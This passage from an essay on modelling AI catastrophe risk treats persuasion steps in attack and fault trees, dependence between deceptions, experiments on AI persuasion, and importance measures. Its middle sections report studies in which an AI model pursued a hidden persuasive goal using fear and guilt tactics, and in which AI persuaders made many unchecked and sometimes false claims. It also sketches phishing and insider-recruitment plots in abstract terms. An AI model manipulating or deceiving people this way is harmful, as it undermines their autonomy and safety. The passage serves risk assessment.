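
No two routes can happen together, so the analyst can simply add them, which again gives 0.028525.

The size of a decision diagram depends on the order of its questions. Ruijters and Stoelinga draw the diagram for one small fault tree with 13 nodes in one order and 9 in another. Even checking whether a given order is the best is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large tree. In the worst case the diagram grows exponentially with the tree, but in practice this approach is usually faster than Boolean algebra. An AI risk model with a handful of shared capabilities probably doesn't need a decision diagram, since an analyst could condition on each capability in a spreadsheet. Decision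 diagrams become worthwhile for trees with many repeated events.

### Repeated steps in attack trees

Computer security researchers have studied this problem in a form closer to AI misuse. An attack tree is a fault tree in which the top event is an attacker's goal, and an attack–defence tree also includes the defender's countermeasures. In *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, Kordy and Wideł (2018) use the example of a thief trying to steal money from a bank account, in which the step that appears twice is a form of persuasion.

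The thief can use a cash machine or online banking. Online banking requires the victim's user name and password, and phishing is one way to get each of them, so the tree contains phishing twice. But a single fake website would collect both. Phishing costs 70 units, stealing the victim's phone to get past the bank's text-message check costs 60, and making the transfer costs 10, for a total of 140. The bottom-up method counts phishing twice, for a total of 210. This makes the cash machine appear cheaper, at 165 for a hidden camera, watching the victim enter the PIN, stealing the card and withdrawing the money.

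The bottom-up method therefore gets both the cheapest attack and its cost wrong. A bank using it might spend money protecting cash machines while online banking remained the cheaper target. A catastrophe model could mislead in the same way by making a plot that relies repeatedly on persuasion look harder than one that relies on several unrelated skills.

Kordy and Wideł's solution resembles conditioning. Their algorithm first evaluates the tree with the cost of phishing set to zero, which gives 70, then adds that cost once to reach 140. It then evaluates the tree with phishing impossible, which gives 165, and keeps the lower figure. Each additional repeated action doubles the number of evaluations, unless every successful attack needs that action, in which case the algorithm can add its cost once at the end. Fila and Widel (2019) extended the approach to several quantities at once, including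 cost, time, difficulty and probability.

Kordy and Wideł also proved that, for a large class of quantities, the bottom-up method gives the correct result with repeated actions if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. The skill an attack requires has this property, because it is the skill needed for the hardest step. A plot that needs an expert persuader twice still needs only an expert persuader. Costs and probabilities lack this property, because costs add and probabilities multiply. An analyst could therefore use the bottom-up method to find the minimum persuasive ability a plot requires, which is useful for setting a capability threshold, but not to find the plot's probability.

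However, two boxes with the same label do not always represent the same event. In *Evil Twins*, Bossuat and Kordy (2017) distinguish "cloned" nodes, which stand for one act that counts everywhere it appears, from "twin" nodes, which stand for separate acts of the same kind. In their example, a student steals an exam paper and its solutions from a teacher's laptop. The student needs to get access to the laptop only once to steal both files, so the two access nodes are clones. Each file has to be copied to a memory stick separately, so the two copying nodes are twins. The bottom-up method counts the 45 minutes needed for access twice and gives a total of 210 minutes for the theft, while counting them once gives 165.

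The right way to count a shared step can also depend on what the analyst wants to know. Bossuat and Kordy describe an intruder who picks the lock of a building and then the lock of an office inside it. Lock-picking belongs once in a list of the skills the intruder needs, but twice in a list of the intruder's actions.

Similarly, the availability of a capable persuader is one event, however many steps depend on it, but the conversations with the employee and the control-room operator are separate acts. The persuader might convince the employee but not the operator. Labeling both conversations "persuasion succeeds" and treating them as clones excludes this possibility, while treating them as independent omits their common cause. It is better to have one event for the persuader's availability and a separate event for each conversation, covering whatever could go wrong in it. The conversation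 events may still be partly dependent, for example because the employee and the operator had the same security training. Kordy and Wideł's method leaves open how to treat such weaker connections.

### What SaferAI's rules do to repeated persuasion

Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI address the problem partly through rules about which steps to include. In their method, modellers should leave out any step whose ways of failing repeat those of an earlier one. They should also avoid steps that introduce dependencies, meaning steps whose different outcomes would send the attack down different paths.

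If two persuasion steps can fail only because no capable persuader is available, leaving out the second gives the exact result, 0.2 instead of 0.04. This is equivalent to applying the idempotent law.

The rule is harder to apply when the second step can also fail for a reason of its own. Suppose the control-room operator phones a supervisor before ignoring an alarm, and the call has a 0.5 probability of stopping the attack even if the persuader is good.

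| Treatment of the second persuasion step | Calculation | Probability that both steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Include it as an independent step | 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.5) | 0.02 |
| Leave it out | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Include only the risk from the phone call | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |

The correct answer is 0.1. Treating the step as independent makes the estimate five times too low, and leaving it out makes the estimate twice as high as it should be. Leaving it out would be the safer mistake if the only aim were to avoid underestimating the risk, but it would also remove the phone call from the model, along with any benefit from making such calls compulsory. That omission would be serious because Murray and colleagues want their models to show at which stages of an attack money for defence is best spent.

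Their method already offers a better option, because experts estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. An expert who knows that the persuader has already fooled one employee should answer 0.5 for the second step, since the persuader's ability is no longer in doubt, and multiplying the estimates then gives the correct probability. Leaving the step out is a reasonable shortcut only if that conditional probability is close to one.

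This relies on the experts keeping the condition in mind, which may be difficult when they estimate uplift from benchmark results. If a model scores well on a persuasion test, an expert might raise the probability of both deceptions because the persuader is now more likely to be good enough, which would count the same improvement twice. The second estimate should rise only if AI also helps with what can still go wrong in the second deception, for example by imitating the supervisor's voice on the phone.

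The rule against steps that lead to different paths also causes a problem because attackers often use persuasion as one option among several. If the employee refuses to reveal the password, the attackers may look for a software flaw instead. A modeller who follows the rule strictly would have to leave out this choice or model each route as a separate scenario. If both scenarios later rely on the same persuader to deal with the alarm, S appears in both models, and combining their results as if they were independent would give the wrong total.

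Murray and colleagues' Bayesian networks can represent a shared cause within a scenario by giving several steps a common parent node, such as the attacker's skill. Where alternative paths share nodes, the method calculates those nodes directly instead of combining the totals for each path. A parent node for the persuader would correctly handle both deceptions in the grid attack, but it would have no effect on the separate biological and military models. To calculate the chance of two disasters in the same period, someone would have to connect all three models to a single node for S.

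## Whether success at one persuasion step predicts success at another

Connecting the three risk models through a single node for S assumes that persuasion is one ability. Under this assumption, if there is a persuader who could recruit an insider for the biological attack, there is also one who could trick an employee of the grid operator and one who could convince officials of a false threat. But these tasks are quite different, because recruiting an insider might take months of friendly conversation, a fraudulent message to the employee has to work within minutes, and officials in a military crisis can check what they hear against other sources.

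Suppose instead that each plot needs its own kind of persuader, that each kind has an illustrative probability of 0.2, and that the three are independent. The chance that the biological attack and the grid attack both happen is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With one shared persuader, it is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The right figure probably lies between these two, depending on how strongly success at one kind of persuasion correlates with success at another. Engineers can model these intermediate cases in several ways.

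### The beta factor

The simplest model of how success at two persuasion steps could be related comes from work on backup equipment. Two pumps can fail separately, or they can fail together because the same contractor installed both badly. Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure. It requires a shared cause and something that links the components to it, such as the same design, maintenance crew or room. With persuasion, the shared cause might be a capable AI system, and the link between two victims might be that they had the same security training or use the same messaging service.

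The beta factor (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. Analysts often choose its value with a checklist about how similar and how well separated the components are. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a reliability software manual, the basic model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

An analyst can apply this to persuasion by treating each successful deception as a failure of somebody's defences. If two deceptions each have a 0.2 probability of succeeding, and half of that comes from a common cause, the common cause makes both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Both might also succeed by coincidence, each for its own reasons. The basic model ignores such coincidences, which is harmless for a pump that fails one time in a thousand but not for events this likely. With a β of 0.1, the model gives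 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, half the 0.04 for two independent deceptions, even though a common cause should raise the figure. Including the coincidences gives about 0.053.

The assumption that everything fails together is also too strong when applied to people, because some employees are more careful than others. It suits a software flaw that exists on every computer in a company. But if a persuader could fool ten employees as surely as two, requiring more people to approve a dangerous action would give no protection against that persuader.

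### The five levels in human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators make mistakes, uses a graded scale instead. The scale comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in NUREG/CR-1278, a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. The analyst judges how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has its own equation for the probability that the second task fails if the first has failed.

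All five equations are versions of a single formula, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show. In slightly simplified notation it is

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = d + (1 − d) × k

where *k* is the probability that the second task fails when nothing connects it to the first, and *d* is the degree of dependence. When *d* is 0, the first failure makes no difference, and when *d* is 1, the second failure is certain. THERP sets *d* at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

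The equations describe one failure following another. A deception succeeds when its victim fails to see through it, so the equations also apply to a series of deceptions if the analyst counts the victims' failures rather than the attacker's. The table applies the equations to two deceptions, each with an illustrative 0.2 probability of success.

| Level of dependence | *d* | Second succeeds, given the first | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
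|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.352 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 0.314 | 0.063 | 0.337 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If an attacker needs both deceptions to work, success is five times as likely under complete dependence as under none. Independence is better for an attacker who needs only one, because failing at the first deception then doesn't make the second less likely to work. The dependence levels are also unevenly spaced. Choosing wrongly between zero and moderate changes the estimated chance that both deceptions work by about half, while choosing wrongly between moderate and high changes it by nearly a factor of two.

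Yang and Park point out that the values of *d* had no documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. To show how a revision could work, Yang and Park calculated *d* from the mistakes of student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. If the first action fails in *w* trials and both actions fail in *m* of them, then

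d = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

The eight pairs of actions gave values from about 0.2 to 1. Each value depends on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. In all eight pairs, at least one student failed both actions, which favours high values.

The same formula would work for persuasion. Suppose researchers test 100 persuaders on two tasks. 20 persuaders succeed at the first task, 12 of those also succeed at the second, and the chance of success at the second task by itself is 0.2. Then *d* = (12 − 20 × 0.2) / (20 × 0.8) = 0.5, which is THERP's high level of dependence. But the 100 persuaders would have to differ in ability. If they were all copies of one AI model, the experiment could not show whether persuaders who are better at the first task are also better at the second.

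The lowest level on THERP's scale is zero dependence, but dependence can also be negative, so assuming independence does not always give the lowest estimate of the chance that two steps both succeed. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe negative dependence as the case where success makes a later error more likely, or an error makes a later success more likely. For example, an employee who has just given away a password might become suspicious and report it, and the company might then warn the control room. If the warning cuts the chance of the second deception from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance that both succeed is 0.02, compared with 0.04 if the deceptions were independent.

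### A hidden node for ability

Neither method includes the reason two deceptions tend to succeed together, but a Bayesian network can include it as a node for the persuader's ability, with an arrow to each deception. Statisticians call this node hidden because nobody observes the ability directly. Once the ability is fixed, the deceptions are independent in the network.

Suppose, for illustration, that the available persuader is skilled with probability 0.2. A skilled persuader succeeds at each deception with probability 0.8 and an unskilled one with probability 0.05. The overall chance for one deception is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, as before. The chance that both succeed is

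0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13

which is slightly above THERP's high level. The shared event S in the earlier calculations is the extreme version of this network, in which a skilled persuader always succeeds and an unskilled one never does.

The network is most useful when there is new evidence. One successful deception raises the probability that the persuader is skilled from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that the next deception succeeds to 0.65. A second success raises the chance of a third to 0.79. THERP's equations would leave it at 0.65 because they depend only on the preceding task. If the first attempt fails, the chance that the second succeeds falls to about 0.09. An analyst could enter the result of a laboratory persuasion test in the same way, and this would change the estimate for every step that depends on persuasive ability.

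Modelling dependence between the steps requires more estimates than assuming they are independent, which is the usual assumption but rarely justified. Five parameters make ten pairs and ten parameters make 45, and experts would have to estimate a correlation for each pair. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra estimates may be greater than the error they were meant to correct, and see this as a good reason to keep models small.

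Adding a hidden node for persuasion ability reduces the number of probabilities that must be estimated. Ten persuasion steps with one ability node need 21, two for each step and one for the ability, though these are still guesses. If experts could say only that a skilled persuader succeeds between 50% and 95% of the time, and the chance of success at a single deception stayed at 0.2, the chance that both deceptions succeed could be anything from 0.06 to 0.18. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 0.04 that independence would give. It therefore seems better to include the node when two steps clearly rely on the same skill, and to leave out connections whose direction nobody knows. Which steps rely on the same skill is an empirical question.

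### One AI model in three domains

The broadest comparison across topics is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reports nine studies on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example about how to divide savings between a safe fund and a risky one. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it by signing a petition, asking to speak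 to an adviser, or giving up part of a small bonus.

The model did best in finance, where both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus on the investment they had chosen. In public policy, both versions were better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures, but not at getting donations. In health, the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the cards did, but neither version significantly affected what people did. The version without manipulation instructions was also worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held.

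*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the results, concludes that "success in one domain does not predict success in another". The paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that no domain was highly predictive of the others.

This is a good reason to test each domain separately, but it does not show that dependence between persuasion steps is low. Akbulut and colleagues tested one AI model, so they could compare how hard the three tasks were for it, but they could not tell whether models that are better at one task are also better at another. All the pupils at a school might do worse in physics than in history, yet the same pupils might come top in both. The comparison between domains has other problems. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so the model had to be more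 persuasive to outperform them. The model's safety training may also have made it more rigid on health.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't, but the number of people it persuaded often didn't differ significantly. Counting manipulative tactics therefore can't replace measuring whether persuasion succeeds. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an estimate based on British volunteers might not apply to a power company in another country.

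### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Most other experiments measure opinions. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. Opinions moved 8.3 percentage points further than in a control group when the models were told to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 points further when they were told to use facts and evidence. Knowing personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average.

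These experiments also show that an AI model's persuasiveness depends on more than its general ability. Persuasion improved by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Special training also raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. A hidden node for persuasion should therefore be separate from any node for general capability. Since people can run models of this size on a laptop, one persuasive model could be used in many unconnected plots.

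Catastrophe pathways usually need somebody to act, though. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something non-political.

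The researchers then checked whether the approaches that changed people's opinions most also got the most signatures. The first experiment combined five AI models with three types of conversation, and across the 15 combinations the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

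This is close to what a risk modeller needs, because it compares several persuaders at two tasks, but 15 combinations are too few to settle the question. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.05 among 15 points is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the range for eight points is wider still. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so random variation could easily hide a connection. The result therefore counts against assuming complete dependence more than it supports assuming independence.

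It matters most for the biological attack in the invented example. Someone trying to recruit an insider would probably look for a person who already had a grievance and try to get them to act on it. Evidence about how well an AI system changes the minds of people who disagree with it may be of little use in predicting success at this kind of recruitment.

Even signing a petition takes almost no effort or risk, and nobody in these experiments risked a job or a prison sentence. Ethical rules limit how much risk researchers can ask participants to take. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and by Hackenburg's groups also did not test fraud, so they did not directly measure the step in which an employee gives away a password. An analyst who uses them for that step is assuming that success at the kinds of persuasion they tested predicts success at fraud, and none of them measured that relationship.

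### AI systems against expert humans

An estimate of uplift depends more on whether AI systems are better than human persuaders at both tasks than on whether one AI model is better than another at both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that directly compared AI systems with human persuaders, in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Most competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

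| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten political issues, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

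AI systems were better than professionals both at changing opinions and at getting small donations. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations in the petition experiments. Good sprinters may not be good long-distance runners, but nearly all of them would beat an untrained person at both distances. Analysts estimating uplift therefore have a reason to raise the probabilities of several written persuasion steps together. However, the AI systems used different instructions in the two contests, so the comparison shows what one system can do with suitable prompting, not that one approach works for everything.

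Other evidence suggests that the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed an AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

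If the advantage comes mainly from sending a lot of text quickly, it may not carry over to other kinds of conversation. In the grid attack, the persuader might get the password by exchanging messages but then have to persuade the control-room operator by telephone, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, so this is a guess, but it suggests that success at one written deception predicts success at another written deception better than at a spoken one. Making many unchecked claims might also work less well on officials in the military crisis, who have staff to check them.

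The effects also faded. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In their comparison with experts, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This decline hardly matters for a plot that needs someone's password today, but it matters a great deal for one that needs an insider to stay committed for half a year, unless the AI system keeps talking to the insider. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations prevent the decline.

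### Finding one susceptible person

Nearly all of these results are averages. An average is the right measure for an attempt to swing an election, where a small shift among millions of voters could be enough. But many plots need only one person, and an average is weak evidence about the most easily persuaded person in a large group.

Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to something extreme after a conversation with an AI system. An experiment with 6,923 participants would include about seven such people. Even if each moved the full 100 points on an opinion scale, they would raise the average by only a tenth of a point, too little for anyone to notice. Researchers also assign participants at random to compare groups fairly, whereas a recruiter chooses whom to approach. The small average benefit of personal details in the 2025 experiments therefore doesn't show that such details would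 help little in selecting a target.

The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of each one. If each conversation has a one in a thousand chance of recruiting someone, a human recruiter who holds 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI system that held 10,000 would almost certainly succeed, even if it were no more persuasive than the human. Making many attempts works better for fraud than for terrorism, because a recruiter who approaches thousands of people about an attack is likely to meet several who call the police.

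That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which brings back the original problem. Suppose an attacker messages 1,000 people, each of whom has an average chance of 0.002 of complying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one person complies is about 0.86. But suppose instead that the attacker has a 0.2 chance of being a skilled persuader, and that a skilled persuader has a 0.01 chance with each person while an unskilled one has none. The average is still 0.002, but the chance that at least one person complies is only about 0.2, because more attempts don't help an unskilled persuader.

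### AI systems as targets

Some of the persuasion tests that developers publish do not involve people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, bases its persuasion results on conversations in which one language model tried to change another's stated opinion. The report covers ten newly released models and concludes that current reasoning models are considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. It also describes a training method that reduced opinion shifts in target models by up to 62%.

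Tests in which AI models try to persuade other models are directly relevant when a step in a pathway is to fool an AI system, such as one that screens a company's email. They are weak evidence about people, who get tired and bored and can ask a colleague. Their main advantage is that they are cheap enough to run with dozens of persuaders on dozens of tasks, which is what researchers need to measure whether success at one task predicts success at another. Before applying the results to people, researchers would have to show that models that persuade other models well also persuade people well.

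### What to assume for the three disasters

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight experts for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*. The experts disagreed about which persuasion scenarios were riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how well AI persuasion works in different contexts. Their disagreement reflects the lack of direct evidence.

A modeller can at least find out how much the answer matters. In the invented example, three abilities, one for each plot, now replace the single event S, and each has a probability of 0.2. The table shows how the chance of two particular disasters both happening varies with the dependence between their two abilities.

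| Level of dependence | Both abilities available | Both disasters happen |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate | 0.063 | 0.00016 |
| High | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| Complete | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

The evidence seems to support different levels of dependence for different pairs of persuasion steps. Two written deceptions in the same grid attack use the same medium and involve similar requests, so high dependence is a reasonable starting point. Recruiting an insider and convincing officials of a false threat have much less in common, so moderate dependence might be more accurate. Both are judgements that a good experiment could overturn. The experiment would need many human and AI persuaders of varying ability, each attempting several tasks, including some where the target had something to lose.

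Until someone runs it, the safe assumption depends on which probability is being estimated. Complete dependence gives the highest probability that two disasters happen together, or that a plot with several deceptions succeeds. Independence gives an only slightly higher probability of at least one disaster among the three than a shared persuader does, so the choice hardly matters for that estimate.

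## Measuring how much of the risk is due to persuasion

An analyst who has decided how far the persuasion steps depend on one another can calculate a total risk. A developer or a government will then probably ask how much of it is due to persuasion. That question has several correct answers, which can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the model and every number in it.

The simplest measure is the share of the risk that would disappear if nobody could carry out the step. In the invented example with one shared persuader, the probability of at least one disaster is 0.0285. Without the persuader (S), it is zero. If the other steps of the biological attack (A1) were impossible, the grid attack and the military crisis could still happen, and the probability of at least one of them would be 0.2 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.0195.

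| Event removed | Remaining probability of at least one disaster | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| S (persuader) | 0 | 100% |
| A1 (other steps, biological attack) | 0.0195 | 32% |
| A2 (other steps, grid attack) | 0.0195 | 32% |
| A3 (other steps, military crisis) | 0.0195 | 32% |

The four shares add up to 195% before rounding. The arithmetic is correct and is the same as in Ord's formula for a risk factor, with zero as the lowest level.

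### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have long made similar calculations using the attributable fraction, most commonly defined as the share of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without some exposure. Some people develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Avoiding either exposure would have prevented their cancer, so they count towards both fractions, as Greenland and Robins (1988) explain in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. Among people with both exposures, the fractions for smoking and asbestos therefore add up to more than one.

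Published percentages for cancer of the oesophagus also add up to more than 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes them from the 2017 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, which attributed 39.1% of deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. The total of 115.8% seems to leave no deaths to attribute to any other cause.

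Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether the fractions from one model may add up to more than 100%. It cites Rowe, Powell and Flegal (2004) for the view that they may, because several factors can contribute to the same case. That view seems right. Each fraction compares the real world with a different imaginary one, in which a single factor is missing and everything else is unchanged, so the differences need not add up to the whole.

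An analyst who wants the shares to total 100% can list the combinations separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for the cancer deaths, under several assumptions. The five factors, each acting alone, account for 41.9% of the deaths, combinations of them for about 33%, and other causes for the remaining 25%. In the invented example, persuasion alone would account for 0% of the risk, because a persuader without a laboratory or malware causes no disaster. Persuasion combined with the other steps of exactly one plot would account for about 95%, and persuasion combined with the other steps of two or three plots for 5%. This method is accurate, but it doesn't give a single figure for persuasion.

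All these calculations concern what would happen if somebody removed a factor, which is different from observing that it is absent. Well-funded groups probably have both better persuaders and better laboratories, so comparing groups with and without good persuaders would exaggerate the effect of persuasion. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks support do-calculus, a mathematical method for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. The modeller still has to draw the arrows correctly, which here means including money as a cause of both better persuaders and better laboratories.

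### Taking part in a disaster and making the difference

"Due to persuasion" can also mean that persuasion played a part, whether or not the disaster would have happened without it. Greenland and Robins separate the two meanings. They call a case of illness "excess" if it would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, and "etiologic" if the exposure helped cause it, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway.

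They illustrate the difference with soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Twenty-four of the soldiers develop leukaemia over 20 years, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%. The radiation could have produced these figures in different ways. It might have caused six new cancers and had no effect on the other 18, in which case the etiologic fraction is also 25%. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, so that six cases moved into the 20-year period from just after it. Then radiation contributed to all 24 cases, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. Both explanations predict the same number of cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the biology rather than a larger study.

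Investigators of AI misuse are likely to face the same problem. Suppose they find AI-written messages in each of 24 attacks on power companies. They would know that AI was involved in all 24, but not how many attacks would have failed, or happened a few months later, if a human had written the messages. A count of incidents that involved AI is therefore closer to an etiologic fraction, while uplift is an excess. Uplift also depends on the period over which it is measured. If AI lets a group recruit its insider in one month instead of twelve, the uplift may be large over half a year and zero over ten years.

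### Four importance measures

In reliability engineering, an importance measure is a number that quantifies how much a total risk depends on one event. Haugen and Rausand define several in *Importance of Basic Events*, including the four in the table below. Q is the probability of the top event, which here is at least one disaster. Q(1) is what Q would be if the event whose importance is being measured were certain, and Q(0) is what Q would be if that event were impossible.

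| Measure | Definition | S | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Q(1) − Q(0) | 0.143 | 0.181 |
| Fussell-Vesely | Probability that a minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given the top event | 100% | 35% |
| Risk reduction worth | Q / Q(0) | Infinite | 1.46 |
| Risk achievement worth | Q(1) / Q | 5 | 7 |

Whether persuasion or the laboratory work ranks higher depends on the measure. Persuasion ranks far higher by risk reduction worth, because removing it leaves no risk. The laboratory work ranks higher by risk achievement worth. If a persuader were certain to be available (S), the total would rise from 0.0285 to 0.143, a factor of five. If A1 were certain, the total would rise to 0.2, a factor of seven. Although S affects all three plots and A1 only one, A1 has the larger effect because its probability can rise twentyfold, while that of S is already 0.2 and can rise only fivefold.

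*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) proposed risk reduction worth for choosing which features of a plant to improve, and risk achievement worth for identifying which existing features most need inspection and maintenance. A safety system that rarely fails has little room for improvement, but the plant may be very dangerous without it.

Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which the total changes as the event's probability changes. An error of one percentage point in the estimate for A1 shifts the total by about 0.0018, and the same error for S shifts it by about 0.0014. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates and then looking for better data on the events with the highest values. They also point out that the measure ignores the event's own probability, which they consider a weakness. For AI risk, it seems sensible to multiply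 Birnbaum's measure by the size of the likely error. An estimate of 0.2 for persuasion could easily be wrong by 0.1, which would shift the total by 0.014. The estimate for A1 can't be more than 0.05 too high.

The Fussell-Vesely figure for A1 is 35%, slightly above the 32% of the risk that removing A1 eliminates. If the biological attack and the grid attack both happen, Fussell-Vesely includes the case because the laboratory work contributed to a disaster, but the grid attack would still have caused one without that work. This gap resembles the one between etiologic and excess cases, and it is small here because two disasters rarely coincide.

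Nuclear operators mostly use Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth to sort equipment into categories. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the choice of definition "somewhat arbitrary" in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the NRC. The committee thought the best way to make decisions was to calculate how each option would change the total risk, and to use importance measures where that is difficult. It also warned that a group of components can be important even if no single component in it is.

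Persuasion is one such group. If the modeller replaces S with three independent abilities, one for each plot, removing any one of them cuts the risk by only 33%, and making one certain multiplies the total risk by 2.3 instead of 5. Removing all three still eliminates the risk. Someone who looked only at the separate entries would conclude that persuasion had become less important, even though the modeller had just divided it into parts.

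### Raising one capability to its plausible maximum

Risk achievement worth assumes that an event becomes certain, which is strange for something as difficult as making a biological weapon. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a more moderate version called bottleneck analysis. The assessor takes one aspect of an AI system at a time, such as a capability or an area of knowledge, and imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while keeping all other aspects fixed. The assessor then looks for harms that have become possible and the level at which each one does. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor would ask how much of a reasoning ability an AI system needs for sophisticated social manipulation.

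Suppose, for illustration, that the plausible maximum is 0.5 for S and 0.1 for A1. Raising S to its maximum multiplies the total risk by 2.5, while raising A1 to its maximum multiplies it by only 1.3. Persuasion again ranks above A1, because the measure no longer assumes that A1 could rise to certainty, which nobody expects.

Bottleneck analysis is mainly a way to discover pathways, though, which the four importance measures can't do. They change the probabilities in an existing tree, while an assessor who imagines a much better persuader may realise that the tree needs another branch. For example, such a persuader might talk a trained biologist into doing the laboratory work. Persuasion would then raise the probability of A1 as well, and holding A1 fixed would understate the effect of persuasion. Wisakanto and colleagues partly deal with this by also having assessors examine pairs of aspects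 for risks that neither creates alone. They accept less depth on each pathway to cover more of them.

### Dividing the risk with the Shapley value

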